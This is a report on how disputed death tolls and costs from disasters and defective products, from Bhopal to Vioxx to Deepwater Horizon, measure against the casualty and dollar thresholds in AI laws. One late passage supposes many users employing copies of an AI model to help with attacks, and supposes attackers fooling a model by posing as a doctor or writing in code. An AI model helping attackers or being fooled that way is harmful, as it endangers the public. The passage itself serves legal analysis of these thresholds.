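The new bridge cost about €202 million, or $230 million. Even at full replacement cost, property loss from the collapse was below a billion dollars, whereas the loss of Baltimore's Key Bridge exceeds that line on the same measure. The collapse may still have reached the line on direct economic loss. The motorway was cut for almost two years in a major port city, and about €670 million in lost business would have brought the total to a billion dollars.

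The bridge's operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, later agreed to a €3.4 billion package with the government, well over the billion-dollar line. Much of it paid for lower tolls and work on other roads, so the total is a poor measure of the value of what fell.

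## What to do when death tolls are disputed

Sources usually agree, to within a few deaths, on how many people a plane crash or a building fire killed. Deaths from gas leaks, radiation and smoke are harder to count because they can occur miles away or years later, often from diseases that also have other causes. Published tolls for the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, range from 1,754 to 30,000.

Even a dispute that large may not affect the casualty test, because 1,754 is far above 50. The Chernobyl nuclear accident and the January 2025 Los Angeles fires are harder to classify. Each had an official toll of about 30, but estimates that include indirect or later deaths are much higher.

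### Why honest counts differ

Every death toll has a cut-off date, even if nobody states it. The Los Angeles County Department of Medical Examiner's *Wildfires update 31st death related to the January wildfires confirmed* (2025) raised the official toll after a team examined human remains in Altadena on July 21, more than six months after the fires began. For Bhopal, some figures cover three days and others cover two decades.

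Some counts include only direct deaths, such as those from burns, while others also include indirect deaths, such as that of a heart patient who could not reach a hospital.

Death tolls can also miss people. Hundreds of thousands fled Bhopal, and some died elsewhere. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* states that in some families nobody survived to report the deaths.

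The toll also depends on who certifies the cause of death and how much proof they require. Down To Earth's *Many relief claims rejected* (1993) found that Bhopal's claims courts were turning down more than half of the death claims for lack of evidence. The gas may well have caused some of those deaths.

A company facing compensation claims would like a low death toll, while a group seeking compensation would like a high one. These motives are a good reason to check how either side produced its figure, but they don't make the figure wrong.

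### The excess-death method

Statisticians can estimate a toll without deciding what killed each person. The formula is:

**Excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected**

The method has five steps:

1. Choose an area and a period.
2. Count everyone who died there in that period, from any cause.
3. Use earlier years to estimate how many people would have died without the disaster, allowing for the season and any long-term trend.
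4. Subtract the expected deaths from the observed deaths.
5. Work out a range for the answer from the uncertainty in the expected number.

Step 3 is the weak point, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the disaster. Suppose 1,070 people die in a region during the month of a chemical fire. Based on earlier years, an estimated 1,000 would have died anyway, with a 95% range of 940 to 1,060. The best estimate is then 70 excess deaths, with a range of 10 (1,070 − 1,060) to 130 (1,070 − 940).

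The best estimate is above the fifty-casualty line, but the range includes 50. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a three in four chance that the true number is above 50. Another statistician who used different earlier years as a baseline might expect 1,030 deaths, which would lower the best estimate to 40.

Choices like this also affect published estimates. *All-Cause Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in a Rural Area* reports 47 or 43 excess deaths in one part of north India in May 2021, depending on how the researchers calculated the expected number of deaths.

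Researchers can also estimate deaths by combining people's exposure to something harmful with the known risk of that exposure. *Health Impact Assessment of the 2020 Washington State Wildfire Smoke Episode* used this method and gave a main estimate of 92 deaths. Correcting the air-monitor readings lowered the estimate to 51, and using a risk figure specific to wildfire smoke lowered it to 38. The uncertainty ranges for all three estimates start at zero, so the study cannot show whether the smoke crossed the fifty-casualty line.

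### Bhopal

On the night of December 2–3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal. The American firm Union Carbide held 50.9% of the Indian company that owned the plant.

One early official figure was 1,754 deaths in the first three days. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), a 1988 court order recorded the government's figure as 2,660 deaths, and the Court assumed about 3,000 when it approved a $470 million settlement with Union Carbide in 1989.

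The government's later figure, 5,295, is the number of death claims it had accepted after considering more than a million claims of all kinds, according to *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* (2011), a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. An earlier parliamentary answer attributes the rise in death claims to the gas's delayed effects.

Other estimates are several times higher. The state government asked for higher compensation for 15,342 deaths, Odisha TV reported, citing a study by the Indian Council of Medical Research. Amnesty International's *India* (2024) says the leak killed at least 22,000 people, and *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives a figure of up to 30,000.

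The independent estimates rely on indirect evidence. For the first days, investigators used evidence from burial grounds, the number of funeral shrouds and accounts from truck drivers who had moved bodies. For later years, Amnesty extrapolated from the medical council's figures. Amnesty found no sign that the government had tried to systematically record deaths from the gas over the first 20 years.

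The true toll is probably well above 5,295, since many families could not have proved their claims. But the highest estimates have much weaker support, and nobody can now make a reliable count.

The Indian government's interests changed over time. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to cover any shortfall in the settlement fund, so a higher toll could have cost it money. The government opposed victims' attempts to reopen the settlement. But in 2010 it asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more, arguing that the settlement had assumed too few deaths and injuries. The court refused in 2023.

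Bhopal crosses the casualty line whichever death toll is used, because even the lowest is 34 times the 51 deaths needed. The disaster did much less damage to property than to people. Only 547 of the 574,376 cases in which the government awarded compensation were for loss of property.

### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. In *Chernobyl at 40 years*, Gale (2026), a doctor who helped treat the victims, counts 32 early deaths, three from the explosion and 29 from radiation sickness. Gale adds that radioactive iodine in milk later caused about 7,000 extra thyroid cancers in children and adolescents, fewer than ten of them fatal. The total is at most 41 deaths, which is below the fifty-casualty line.

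Projections of later cancer deaths are far higher. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* cites 4,056 deaths, a figure it credits to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gale gives a similar number, about 4,000, but says a United Nations committee predicted that many cancers, not deaths. He says the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected 10,000 cancer deaths. Soon after the accident, some people predicted more than 50,000 deaths.

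These projections depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any extra dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. If a dose gives each person one extra chance in 10,000 of dying from cancer, the model predicts 100 deaths among a million people who receive it. It also predicts 100 deaths if ten million people each receive a tenth of that dose.

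Under the linear model, a tiny risk to each person can add up to thousands of projected deaths. But if doses below some threshold are harmless, most of those deaths would not occur. Gale writes that most scientists accept the linear model, and that the average dose to evacuees and people living on contaminated land equaled three to ten years of natural background radiation in Los Angeles.

Counting cancers is unlikely to settle the dispute. About 40% of people develop cancer at some point, so even without the accident there would be roughly 520,000 cancers among the 1.3 million evacuees and residents. Even if all 4,000 predicted extra cancers occurred in that group, they would raise the total by less than 1%. Gale calls the predictions "fundamentally unverifiable".

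An excess of thyroid cancer is easier to detect because the disease is normally rare. *Cancers after Chornobyl* reports 450 thyroid cancers among people followed in contaminated parts of Ukraine, compared with an expected 347.5, but no excess of solid cancers overall.

Some critics think the official projections are too low. *The Chernobyl Nuclear Catastrophe* (Nussbaum, 2007) cites Russian scientists who disputed the official estimate of how much radioactive material escaped. If the doses were higher than officials believed, the linear model would predict proportionately more deaths.

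Chernobyl caused 32 early deaths, so 19 cancer deaths would be enough to take the toll past 50. That is about one in 200 of the 4,000 cancer deaths that some sources project. Whether the disaster crosses the line therefore depends little on the exact projection and mainly on whether low doses of radiation kill anyone at all.

Serious injuries are a more certain basis than projected deaths for deciding whether Chernobyl crosses the casualty line. Gale's figures imply that more than 170 people survived high doses of radiation. If 19 of them had serious injuries, the total would reach 51 without any projected deaths. Many would have needed more than two days in hospital, so Chernobyl almost certainly crosses the line, although it has too few identified deaths to meet the deaths-only test.

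### The Los Angeles fires

The medical examiner attributes 12 deaths to the Palisades fire and 19 to the Eaton fire, both of which started on January 7, 2025. That August, Eugenio Paglino and two colleagues published an excess-death study in the medical journal JAMA.

The researchers compared deaths in Los Angeles County from January 5 to February 1 with a forecast based on 2018, 2019 and 2024. They left out 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic. The Watchers' *Study estimates 440 excess deaths in Los Angeles County* (2025) gives their results:

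| | Number | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths observed | 6,371 | |
| Deaths expected | 5,931 | 5,627 to 6,240 |
| Excess deaths | 440 | 131 to 744 |
| Excess deaths, counting to March 1 | 332 | −134 to 812 |

The 440 deaths include the 31 official ones, according to Boston University's *Death Count for 2025 LA County Wildfires Likely Higher than Records Show* (2025). The researchers think the other 409 people died partly because of smoke or disruptions to health care. The whole range is above 50 for the shorter period, but the range for the longer period includes both zero and 50.

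The strongest objection comes from Edward Livingston, a doctor. In *No, The LA Fires Did Not Cause Excess Deaths as Reported*, he repeated the analysis for Ventura and San Bernardino counties, which he says were upwind of the smoke, and found the same pattern of excess deaths. If he is right, something other than the fires, such as a bad season for winter viruses, may explain much of the increase. The study's range does not account for this possibility, because it assumes that the forecast would have been accurate if there had been no fires.

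Ventura is an imperfect comparison because it had fires of its own that month. The researchers also ran their analysis with a control group, which gave slightly lower estimates, according to HealthDay's *440 deaths in Los Angeles County reported due to January 2025 wildfires* (2025).

Evidence from hospitals and clinics is mixed. Kajita, Chang and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Use During the Los Angeles County Wildfires, January 2025*, found that emergency visits fell by 9% just after the fires began, with no clear rise in heart and lung cases. But *The 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires and Outpatient Acute Healthcare Utilization* found that virtual appointments for heart and lung problems were 35% above the expected level at one large health provider. Some sick people may have stayed away from hospitals.

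The 440 figure may be much too high, but the two fires together would reach 51 deaths with only 20 indirect deaths. That is about 5% of the 409 indirect deaths the figure implies, so their combined toll quite likely crossed the fifty-casualty line.

The AI laws apply the fifty-casualty line to a single incident, however, and the fires began separately. To cross it, Eaton would need 32 indirect deaths and Palisades 39. The study does not divide the deaths between the two fires. If together they caused at least 131, one of them must have caused at least 66, but nobody can say which.

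### Identified deaths or excess deaths

| Disaster | Official or identified deaths | Estimates including indirect or later deaths | Does the estimate change the deaths-only result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | 1,754 to 5,295 | About 15,000 to 30,000 | No, it crosses either way |
| Chernobyl | At most 41 | Thousands | Yes |
| Los Angeles fires, combined | 31 | 440 (131 to 744) | Yes, if the study is right |

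Identified deaths are easier to prove than excess deaths because a court can examine the evidence for each one and a defendant can challenge it. An excess-death study cannot show which people the disaster killed. Andrew Stokes, senior author on the Los Angeles study, told the Center for Health Journalism that "we can't really explain why" the 440 died (*The devastating toll of wildfires on health*).

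Counting identified deaths is often quicker too. Doctors or officials had pronounced 28 of the 31 Los Angeles victims dead within two weeks of the start of the fires, whereas the JAMA study took seven months. Bhopal is an exception because the claims there took decades. The Supreme Court warned that requiring evidence for every claimant would have helped Union Carbide and harmed the victims.

The excess-death method is also too imprecise for some disasters near the line. When a forecast is close to 6,000 deaths, as in Los Angeles, chance can move the count by about 150 in either direction, so a disaster that caused 60 indirect deaths there could go unnoticed. In a smaller area, chance moves the count by fewer deaths, but there may be too few deaths for a reliable forecast. In Firehouse's *Hundreds of Deaths May be Linked to Eaton and Palisades Wildfires*, Stokes said the method would be "almost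 impossible" to use for the Camp Fire, which burned a more rural part of California.

The case for counting excess deaths is that they come closer to the true harm. Someone who dies because smoke worsened a heart condition is as much a victim as someone who dies in the flames. Counting only identified deaths also rewards poor record-keeping, since a government that never investigates will report a low toll.

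The AI laws refer to "death" without specifying which of these methods to use. A statute based on identified deaths would have to specify who certifies them, by what date, and when a missing person counts as dead. A statute using excess deaths would have to name the agency that makes the estimate, set rules for choosing the area, period and baseline years, and specify whether the best estimate or the low end of the range must exceed 50. If the low end must exceed 50, the Los Angeles fires would cross the line if counting stopped on February 1, but not if it continued to March 1.

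Whether to use estimated or identified deaths also depends on what the number is for. A developer assessing the risk of a future disaster has no victims to identify, so it has to use estimates, and it would make sense to include indirect deaths. Identified deaths are better for deciding whether an actual incident crossed the line, especially if a penalty depends on the answer.

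## Defective cars and medicines: deaths spread over many separate events

A faulty car part or a harmful drug can kill far more than 50 people, one or two at a time, in different places and often over several years. The AI laws count casualties from "a single incident", so whether this accumulated harm meets the fifty-casualty threshold depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

### The General Motors ignition switch

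General Motors (GM) put a weak ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other cars from the 2003 to 2007 model years. It failed like this:

1. A mechanism in the switch was supposed to hold the key in the "Run" position. GM's lower limit for the turning force was 15 newton-centimeters, but an engineer at the supplier reported a figure as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.
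2. A bump from the driver's leg could therefore turn the key to "Accessory" while the car was moving.
3. The engine stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes.
4. The front airbags could also stop working.
5. If the car then crashed, they would not inflate.

GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the US Senate that GM engineers had known about the stalling from the start but had not considered it a safety problem. Those who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags.

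Investigators had to link each death to the switch separately. After a 2006 Cobalt crash killed two teenage girls, a state trooper named Young found the switch in the Accessory position and saw that the airbags had not inflated. He also found five complaints from other Cobalt owners about stalling, and a GM bulletin to dealers that described the problem. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM had a copy of his report by 2007.

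GM's own investigators took much longer, partly because the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one in 2006 but kept the old part number. Cars from 2008 onward had a very different accident record from older ones, although their switches were listed as identical. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer discovered the change in 2013 by taking switches apart and comparing them. GM started the recall in February 2014.

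The death toll from GM's defective ignition switch depends on the standard of proof. GM first counted 13 deaths and had acknowledged 15 by September 2015 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). GM's compensation fund accepted 124 of 473 death claims. CNNMoney (2015) reported that the switch "killed 124 people", but the fund did no rigorous engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused any particular death, according to its final report (reprinted in Autoblog, 2015).

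The fund also ignored the drivers' own mistakes. The files for 92 of the 124 death claims contained clear evidence of mistakes such as speeding, drunk driving or not wearing a seat belt. The switch could still have contributed to these deaths, because a working airbag might have saved a speeding driver. The true toll is probably between 15 and 124.

These were small cars, so no single crash came near 51 casualties. Together, the 124 deaths are well over the casualty line. GM's figure of 15 deaths would reach it only with another 36 serious injuries, which is plausible because the fund also compensated 275 injured people.

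Gulf Times reported that the defect cost GM more than $2 billion, including $594.5 million from the fund and a $900 million settlement with the Justice Department. Very little of this was property loss. Even if each of the fund's 399 accepted claims came from a separate crash that destroyed a $20,000 car, the cars would have been worth about $8 million in total.

### Takata's airbag inflators

An airbag inflator burns a chemical propellant to fill the bag with gas in a fraction of a second. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate, the compound that exploded in Beirut. Years of humidity can degrade the propellant so that it burns too fast. The pressure then bursts the metal housing and throws fragments at the driver or passenger, which can make an otherwise harmless collision fatal.

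A burst inflator leaves physical evidence, so officials can link a death to it more confidently than they can link one to GM's switch, though this may still take years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, confirmed the 28th American death from an inflator in September 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). The driver had died in Alabama in 2018.

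The death toll from Takata's air bag inflators has grown slowly. Fortune (2016) reported 11 deaths in the US and five in Malaysia by October 2016. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) reported 16 in the US, and Dealership Guy, a trade newsletter, still reported 28 twelve years after the 2014 recall. By then the inflators had injured about 400 Americans, and more than 4.8 million vehicles still needed repairs.

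The known deaths from Takata's airbags do not pass 50, even when added together. The American deaths and the five in Malaysia total 33, though later deaths abroad would raise the figure. If just 18 of the American injuries were serious, fewer than one in twenty, deaths and serious injuries together would reach 51, so the accumulated harm almost certainly crosses the casualty line.

Takata agreed to pay $1 billion in criminal penalties in 2017, CollisionWeek reported. Automakers also had to replace about 67 million inflators in the US, which would cost over $1 billion even at $15 each. Most of that money was spent to prevent future harm, as with the cladding repairs after Grenfell. But the propellant in many of these inflators had physically deteriorated, which might count as property damage. A lawyer would therefore have a better argument here than for the grounded 737 MAX aircraft, which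 were undamaged. The obvious objection is that the inflators were already defective when the owners bought them.

### Firestone's tires

A steel-belted radial tire has two steel belts under the tread. In some Firestone tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, cracks started at the edge of the upper belt, where rubber sticks poorly to the cut ends of the steel cords. The cracks spread between the belts, usually over several years, until the tread and upper belt tore off. Drivers could then lose control, especially at high speed.

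When NHTSA opened its investigation into Firestone tires in May 2000, it knew of four deaths. By September 2001 it had reports of 192 deaths and over 500 injuries, according to its *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001). Publicity probably brought many older crashes to light. Firestone's claims records listed 74 deaths by March 2001, and WardsAuto reports 271.

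All of those totals except the first are above 50, but an Explorer carries only a few people. Firestone blamed the Explorer's design for the rollovers, but NHTSA rejected that argument. Ford set aside $3 billion to replace tires, according to Money Digest's *One Of The Largest Tire Recalls In Recent History Cost Ford Billions*, but this too was mostly the cost of preventing crashes.

### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004. It caused fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers but raised the risk of heart attacks.

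The first clear warning came from Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The Vioxx group had more heart attacks. But *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favored the second explanation.

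A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, report the results for 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps:

| | Vioxx, 25 mg a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| People with a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke | 46 | 26 |
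| Events per 100 people per year | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The risk with the drug was 1.92 times the risk without it, with a 95% range of 1.19 to 3.11. The difference appeared only after 18 months, and the two groups had similar death rates. Merck withdrew the drug. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, used a narrower set of outcomes and a longer follow-up. It gives 59 events with the drug and 34 without it, and its results are compatible with a risk that began early.

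David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), led a study of ordinary patients published in 2005. His team used the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan, who had taken Vioxx or a related painkiller. They found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease (heart attacks that required a hospital stay, or sudden cardiac deaths), of which 2,210 were fatal. They matched these patients with about 31,500 other members of the same age, sex and region and compared the share of each group taking Vioxx at the time, a design called a nested case-control study.

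Vioxx users had 1.59 times the odds of serious heart disease compared with users of a rival drug, Celebrex (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). Above 25 mg a day, the odds were 3.58 times as high, but that estimate is imprecise (1.27 to 10.11) because only ten patients with heart disease and eight controls were taking that much. The result also depended on the comparison group. Compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers, Vioxx users had 1.34 times the odds, and the confidence interval just included no difference.

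### The excess-risk formula

Researchers can turn a relative risk into a number of deaths:

**Excess deaths = users × baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)**

The baseline risk is a person's chance of dying in the period if they don't use the product. Subtracting one from the relative risk leaves only the extra risk.

Suppose a million people take a drug for a year. Without it, 5 in every 1,000 would die. The drug's relative risk of death is 1.2, which means 20% more deaths. The excess is 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.2, or 1,000 deaths.

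Among the same million people, a far smaller relative risk of 1.0102 would still cause 51 extra deaths, enough to pass 50. Probably nobody would notice, because about 5,000 of these people would die anyway, and chance alone could move that number by about 140 in either direction.

Graham's team made this kind of calculation for Vioxx, using heart disease cases instead of deaths. The inputs were:

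- 106.7 million US prescriptions, 17.6% of them for a high dose
- a baseline of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year
- relative risks from Merck's own trials, of 5 at high doses and 2 at the standard dose

The result was 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the US. Assuming an average prescription of about 25 days, or 7.3 million years of use in all, gives the same range.

Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the Senate that 30% to 40% of these people probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. He compared the cases to two to four airliners "dropping from the sky" every week for five years. Each of those crashes would far exceed the fifty-casualty line, but each heart attack is a separate event with one victim and falls below it.

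The estimate could be much too high. High-dose users account for nearly half of it, and their relative risk of 5 came from the trial that had no placebo group. A British study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, compared current with past users and found a relative risk of only 1.18 for major heart and circulation problems. Using 1.18 for everyone in the American calculation gives a rough figure of 10,000 to 16,000 extra cases. If 27% of those were fatal, as in the Kaiser records, at least 2,800 people died, which is still more than fifty times the casualty line.

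### Why nobody could prove which heart attacks Vioxx caused

Leonel Garza died of a probable heart attack in Texas in 2001, aged 71, after about 25 days on Vioxx. He had already had a heart attack and a quadruple bypass. A jury awarded his family $32 million, which the trial court reduced. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the case in 2011.

The Supreme Court of Texas explains the problem with an example in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011). Suppose 6 people in 1,000 get a disease without a drug and 9 in 1,000 get it with the drug. The drug caused three of the nine cases, but nobody can tell which three, so each patient's disease is more likely to have had another cause. The drug is the more likely cause of any one case only if it more than doubles the risk, to above 12 in 1,000.

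In general, the chance that the drug caused a given user's illness is:

**(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk**

The formula gives 80% for VIGOR's relative risk of about 5 and 48% for APPROVe's 1.92. In the example of the million users, there is a one in six chance that the drug caused any given death, even though it certainly killed about 1,000 people. The formula is an approximation because it ignores differences between patients and assumes that the study measured the risk correctly. The Texas court accepted that, with this sort of evidence, "science cannot tell us" what caused one person's injury.

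In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4 billion for heart attacks and $850 million for strokes to settle most of the American claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re* (2010), a transcript of a hearing on the settlement, reports that 59,365 people registered. They had to produce medical records from the time of the event. Fortune (2007) adds that the evidence had to suggest that the patient had used Vioxx during the two weeks before the illness. These rules required evidence that a person had taken Vioxx and then fallen ill, but not that the drug had caused the illness.

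Merck also paid $1.9 billion in legal costs and $950 million to resolve a government case over its marketing, according to Wealth Professional. Together with the settlement, these payments total $7.7 billion. None of the money was for damaged property, so Vioxx falls outside the billion-dollar line even under the broadest definition of an incident.

### Contaminated medicines

Contaminated medicines can also kill people in many places, but investigators can often identify the victims. In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney failure after taking syrups that contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, two toxic industrial chemicals. The Indian manufacturer denied responsibility, and Indian officials said their tests had found no contamination. In Indonesia, more than 200 children died that year in a similar outbreak, which officials traced to syrups from several companies.

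Diethylene glycol in a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans in 1937, and Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring safety testing of new drugs.

In 2012, doctors across the US gave patients steroid injections that contained mold. The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, had made them in three batches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections, including many cases of meningitis, and 64 deaths in 20 states. Prosecutors later put the deaths at more than 100.

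These victims were much easier to identify than those of Vioxx. Fungal meningitis is rare, clinics knew who had received the injections, and laboratories found the same mold in patients and in unopened vials. Sudden kidney failure is also rare in young children, so almost every case among exposed children is an excess case.

Under the counting rule used for other disasters, a single contaminated batch is one incident, because the contamination was the trigger and a nurse who gave the injection correctly did not cause a new accident. But in each GM crash, something else also had to go wrong on the road.

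Counting by batch could still split an outbreak. If the 64 meningitis deaths were spread evenly over the three batches, each would have caused about 21, too few for the deaths-only test. But at least one batch must have caused about 250 of the infections, most of them serious enough to need hospital treatment, so that batch crosses the casualty line. The Gambian deaths are harder to classify because they involved four products, and dividing the total of about 70 among them could leave each product below fifty. In Indonesia, one could count the deaths from each company's syrup separately or group them by a shared supply of contaminated ingredients.

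### One event, one defect or one decision

Lawyers could argue for at least three readings of "a single incident". They give these results for the casualty line:

| Case | One event | One defect | One decision to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Misses | Crosses on the fund's count | Crosses on the fund's count |
| Takata | Misses | Crosses if serious injuries count | Depends on whether each automaker's decision is separate |
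| Firestone | Misses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Vioxx | Misses | Crosses on statistical estimates | Crosses on statistical estimates |
| Meningitis outbreak | Crosses if a batch is one event | Crosses | Crosses |

Counting each event separately matches ordinary English and keeps the word "single" from being redundant. It also fits the reporting rules, since a developer can meet a deadline only if the incident has a date. Legislators could have written a wider definition. Standard American liability insurance defines an "occurrence" to include repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions, but the AI laws contain nothing like that. The drawback of counting separately is that a product like Vioxx can kill thousands of people without reaching the casualty line.

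Suppose 200 people in different cities each use a copy of the same AI model to help with an attack, and each attack kills two people. If each attack counts as a separate incident, no incident has more than two deaths, although 400 people die in total. A coordinated cyberattack by thousands of copies is a single incident, however many places it affects.

Counting by defect would group those 400 deaths together if the same flaw in the model allowed every attack. Car-safety law already counts failures by defect. NHTSA's Firestone report cites a 1975 court ruling that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and officials can prove a defect from the part's failure record without finding the engineering cause. The approach suits software because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, just as the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had the same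 version of MCAS.

It is hard to decide where one defect ends and another begins. GM's investigators struggled for years because two different switches had the same part number, and a tendency that a model learns from data has no part number. If one attacker fooled the model by posing as a doctor and another by writing in code, a lawyer could argue that they exploited one flaw or two. Retraining the model might leave the flaw in place, change it or replace it with a similar one.

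The argument for counting deaths by decision is that companies control their decisions. A single GM engineer approved a switch below specification, and GM later rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Merck kept selling Vioxx for years after the VIGOR trial. The AI laws also focus on what developers choose to do, and California's definition of catastrophic risk covers building, storing, using or releasing a model.

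But that definition is also evidence against this reading, because it refers to a release that contributes to harm and an incident from which the harm arises, so the release and the incident appear to be different things. It can also be hard to say which decision matters. GM, for example, approved the switch in 2002, chose not to change it in 2005, and began concealing the defect from regulators in 2012.

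Counting by decision would also make the line very easy to cross. All the harm that any copy of a model did after its release would go into one total, even if it came from unrelated flaws. If a model had 100 million users, a cause of death that kills one person in 10,000 each year would normally kill 10,000 of them. If using the model raised that risk by only 1%, there would be 100 excess deaths a year. Almost any widely used product could do that much harm, and probably nobody could detect it.

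The one-event reading fits the present wording best, provided that one contaminated batch or one coordinated attack counts as one event. A legislature that wanted to cover accumulated harm could add a separate test, such as more than 50 deaths from the same defect within 12 months. Vioxx would easily meet this test on any of the estimates above, but the time limit would probably exclude GM's switch, because even the 124 deaths the fund counted were spread over about a decade.

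## Industrial accidents with few deaths and very large costs

Some of the most expensive industrial accidents killed few people. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 people and cost BP about $67 billion. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but ruined a nearly new power station. Accidents like these fall well short of the casualty line, so they qualify only if they cross the dollar line. For oil spills, that can depend on whether polluted water and dead wildlife count as lost property.

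### How the Deepwater Horizon blowout happened

BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from a rig owned by Transocean. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes this kind of drilling as a balance of pressures. The crew fills the hole with a heavy fluid, called mud, to hold back the oil and gas in the rock. Oil and gas push into the well if the mud is too light, but mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and leaks away, as it did at Macondo on April 9, 2010. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200.

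The accident happened as the crew was closing up the well:

1. BP lined the well with one long steel tube, although a shorter one would have been easier to cement into fragile rock.
2. Halliburton, the cementing contractor, calculated that the tube needed more than six centralizers, which keep it in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP sent 15 more to the rig but did not use them, partly because a manager feared that pieces would come off in the well.
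3. The cement failed to seal off the oil and gas.
4. On April 20 the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything would leak in. The readings pointed to a leak, but the crew explained them away.
5. The crew then replaced much of the mud with seawater, which was too light to hold back the oil and gas.
6. Gas reached the rig at about 9:40 p.m. and exploded within ten minutes.
7. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well.

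The explosions on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and injured 17, so they caused at most 28 casualties. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Thousands of clean-up workers and coastal residents later received compensation for illnesses, but most of the payments were small and for short-term conditions such as rashes.

Tony Hayward, then BP's chief executive, blamed "a series of complex events, rather than a single mistake or failure", according to Oil and Gas Investor. *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* (Moritis, 2011) reports that the National Commission blamed poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The National Academies emphasized the decision to carry on after repeated pressure tests showed that the cement was not working. That decision probably mattered most. More centralizers might not have saved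 the cement, but a crew that read the test correctly could have kept the heavy mud in place and repaired the seal.

### What the spill cost

BP's estimate of its costs from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. The first figure, in July 2010, was $32.2 billion, including a $20 billion compensation fund (Oilfield Technology, *BP sets out Gulf of Mexico costs*). The total rose to $53.8 billion with a settlement in 2015 (Fortune, 2015), $61.6 billion a year later (BP, 2016) and $65.8 billion by the end of 2017 (BP, 2018). New costs have since become small, at $31 million in 2025 according to BP's accounts, and the yearly charges add up to about $67 billion.

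These are costs before tax. Claims Journal (2016) also reports $44 billion after tax deductions, but the deductions shift part of the cost to governments without reducing it. The $67 billion total includes the roughly $7.3 billion that BP still owed at the end of 2025, because BP counted that money when it agreed to pay. The total excludes most of what other companies paid, such as Transocean's $1.4 billion in penalties.

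| Cost | Approximate amount | Narrowest money count that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| The rig, at its insured value | $560 million | Property loss |
| The well | $150 million | Property loss |
| The escaped oil | $240 million | Property loss, if BP owned it |
| Response and clean-up | Over $14 billion | Direct economic loss for the emergency work, total cost for the rest |
| Early claims, mostly for lost income | Over $6 billion | Direct economic loss |
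| Restoring nature | Up to $8.8 billion | Total cost, unless nature is property |
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion | Total cost |
| Criminal penalties | $4 billion | Total cost |

Property loss is close to the billion-dollar line. Together, the rig, the well and the oil were worth about $950 million in 2010, or $1.4 billion in today's dollars. The oil estimate assumes the 3.2 million barrels reported in International Business Times' *BP puts Gulf of Mexico oil spill costs at $62bn*, at about $75 each. A lawyer could object that BP had only leased the right to extract the oil. Without the oil, the total is about $710 million in 2010 dollars and just over $1 billion today. Damage to oiled boats and private beaches would add to either total.

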